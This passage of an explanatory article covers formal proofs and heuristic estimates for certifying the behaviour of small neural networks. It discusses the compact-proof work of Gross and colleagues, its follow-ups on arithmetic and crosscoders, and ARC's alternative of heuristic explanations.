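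| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Brute force on 20 tokens would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

### How the cases differ from a cover

The ideal function for this task has a short cover. For the answer 50, four boxes are enough, one for each position that could hold the 50, with no other token above 50. All 64 answers need at most 256 boxes. If a network were always right, these boxes would describe its decision regions exactly. But an accuracy of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 wrong sequences, and a box containing even one of them is not an implicant. A theorem about accuracy can hold despite these errors, because it certifies how often the network's answer is the largest token without specifying for which sequences.

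The cases inside the proof resemble implicants, because if the network gets the worst sequence in a group right, it provably gets the whole group right. Someone could save the groups that pass as a partial cover. It would need one statement for each of the 2,080 possible pairs of largest and last token, listing which other tokens are safe alongside them. These statements would cover about 95% of all possible inputs. They would leave out the other 5%, where the network is usually right too.

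The program only adds up the groups' sizes, though, and doesn't save the groups, so a reader gets one number instead of a list. The number counts all sequences equally, and Gross and colleagues drew their training data the same way, so here possible and real inputs have the same distribution. Of the four measures used for covers, soundness and the computation needed for checking apply directly, and certified accuracy replaces coverage.

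An accuracy figure is also a weak guarantee. Running one of the networks on 10,000 random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, much more tightly than the cubic proof bounds it. The proof adds certainty, but a theorem that allows 5% of answers to be wrong can't rule out a rare and serious error. Filan raised this point with Gross in *40*, a March 2025 episode of his podcast. Gross replied that one can reweight the cases to emphasise the inputs that matter most, or to prove that the network never fails on them, though the bounds may then be much worse.

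### Proof length and understanding

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. Shorter proofs certified less, and the strategies that stayed useful at short lengths relied on more knowledge of how the network works. They measured this knowledge by counting a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers we would still need to specify the network's behaviour if we accepted the structure the proof assumes.

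Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 answer scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers in total. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of the three large tables and the two small ones, which hold 12,800 numbers, or about 2^14. That is more than the network's 8,320 weights. Gross told Filan that the proofs compress the computation over all inputs rather than the network.

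The number of unexplained dimensions separates brute force from the other proofs better than it separates those proofs from one another. The sub-cubic proofs all have between 2^12 and 2^13 unexplained dimensions, but the accuracy they certify ranges from almost zero to 70%.

Some proofs replace the attention table with a simpler one in which a token's score depends only on its size. This simplification fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the proofs certified more accuracy where it fit better. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation. Two proofs of the same length can therefore differ in tightness because one uses an explanation that fits its network better.

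### Small errors in the worst combination

The simplified attention table leaves out very little. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, and Gross recalled that using the simplified table alone probably makes the network slightly more accurate. But the remainder isn't exactly zero, so a proof has to bound its effect.

If we add 32 errors of 0.01 with random signs, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.06. If we know only their sizes, we have to allow for a total of 0.32. The gap widens when matrices are multiplied. The attention table is a product of four matrices, so each of its entries is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products. With random signs, such a sum is typically about 181 times the size of one product. A worst-case bound has to allow for 32,768 times the size of one product, which is about 181 times the typical size of the sum.

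When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof certified nothing useful. They call the cause structureless noise, because no pattern in the numbers left over after simplification briefly explains why they cancel.

The direct table adds little noise and hardly affects the network's accuracy. But when the researchers bounded the table's errors with a standard matrix approximation alone, certified accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. These are probably among the 64 sequences of four identical tokens.

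In this network we can avoid most of the problem by multiplying the matrices together, because there is nothing non-linear between them. In a deeper network, ReLU units or further attention layers come between the matrices, and a proof has to consider how they respond to every combination of errors. The linear bounds used to compute polytopes loosen from layer to layer for much the same reason.

### Follow-ups and larger models

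Two later projects applied the method to networks trained on arithmetic. One studied addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network approximates an integral by adding up rectangles under a curve, with one hidden unit per rectangle. Gross told Filan that the proof for this part of the network needs little more work than reading the weights and the data once. But its bounds are loose because nobody knows why the rectangles' errors cancel as well as they do. The other project extended the method to group operations, which include clock addition. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound there at the same proof length, but nearly all of the proof dealt with the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

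Gross said that the work began as a search for proofs and became a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise describes it as a method that turns any explanation of a network's mechanism into a test of that explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up involving Gross, outlines how to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform on its training data if the features didn't affect one another. It then bounds the error from ignoring these interactions, layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and interactions between features add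 more. If each of ten layers could double an error, an error entering the first layer could grow about a thousandfold.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. For a typical unit, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from all features. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% when that error was allowed to rise by a fifth. Even so, the bounds for the whole model were vacuous, meaning they proved nothing we didn't already know. They were informative only within single layers of ordinary units, and the paper does not fully treat attention.

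Gross named two main obstacles to compact proofs about larger models. The non-linear parts are the hardest to compress, and noise is hard to remove when it comes from parts of the network that do useful work on other inputs. He didn't expect compact proofs about deployed language models unless developers retrain the models to be easier to interpret. Without retraining, a proof could do little more than run the model on every input and merge a few nearly identical cases. For critical systems, he would rather have a model write ordinary code and prove that the code is correct.

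Another group handled larger models by not trying to prove a claim about all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed in a pretrained transformer on one input, such as an attention head that copies earlier text, and proves that the mechanism persists throughout a small neighbourhood of that input. As with pixels that suffice within a small distance, the guarantee does not cover inputs further away.

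### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that proving guarantees about large networks is unworkable as a long-term goal. It argues that a proof must bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. This means proving that the leftover numbers contain no hidden pattern, which is often infeasible even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

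ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. The guess changes if someone finds more structure. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest token, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

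ARC compares explanations by adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is the number of coincidences in the network that the explanation includes, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know them. In ARC's example, a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with eight inputs always outputs 1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given 0 or 1, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" adds one bit, but an "or" gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Including this adds 23 bits and leaves no other surprise, and in this case the explanation is also a proof.

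*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) showed that such estimates can be efficient. Its method calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs, by tracking the averages of the units' values, how the values vary together, and some finer statistics from layer to layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as random sampling. It also estimated the probabilities of events a hundred times too rare for 5,695 samples to catch reliably. These estimates were within 30% of the true probabilities and took about as much computation as running that many samples.

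These networks had random weights, the setting where assuming no structure is safest. The method has no comparable guarantees for trained networks or for weights that someone has chosen to make it give wrong results. The researchers think handling either case would probably require access to the training history or the selection process.

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that they can be wrong without warning. Suppose two units are each on for half of all inputs, and a network does something dangerous when both are on. If we assume the units are independent, we estimate that this happens for a quarter of inputs. If they are always on together, the true share is a half, and if they are never on together, it is zero. Nothing in the calculation shows which case we are in. A loose proof is safer because the accuracy it certifies can be far too low but never too high.

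ARC's answer is to search for structure thoroughly enough to make the conclusion robust, but it has no settled way to tell when a search has been thorough enough. Until it does, estimates give weaker guarantees than proofs, as an example from Gross shows. A proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attackers running arbitrary code in it, because such code could print. An estimate that unrequested printing is very rare doesn't rule this out, since an attacker would look for the exceptions. As a compromise, Gross suggested proving what can be proved about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the noise. The result would not be a proof, but less of it would be open to silent error.
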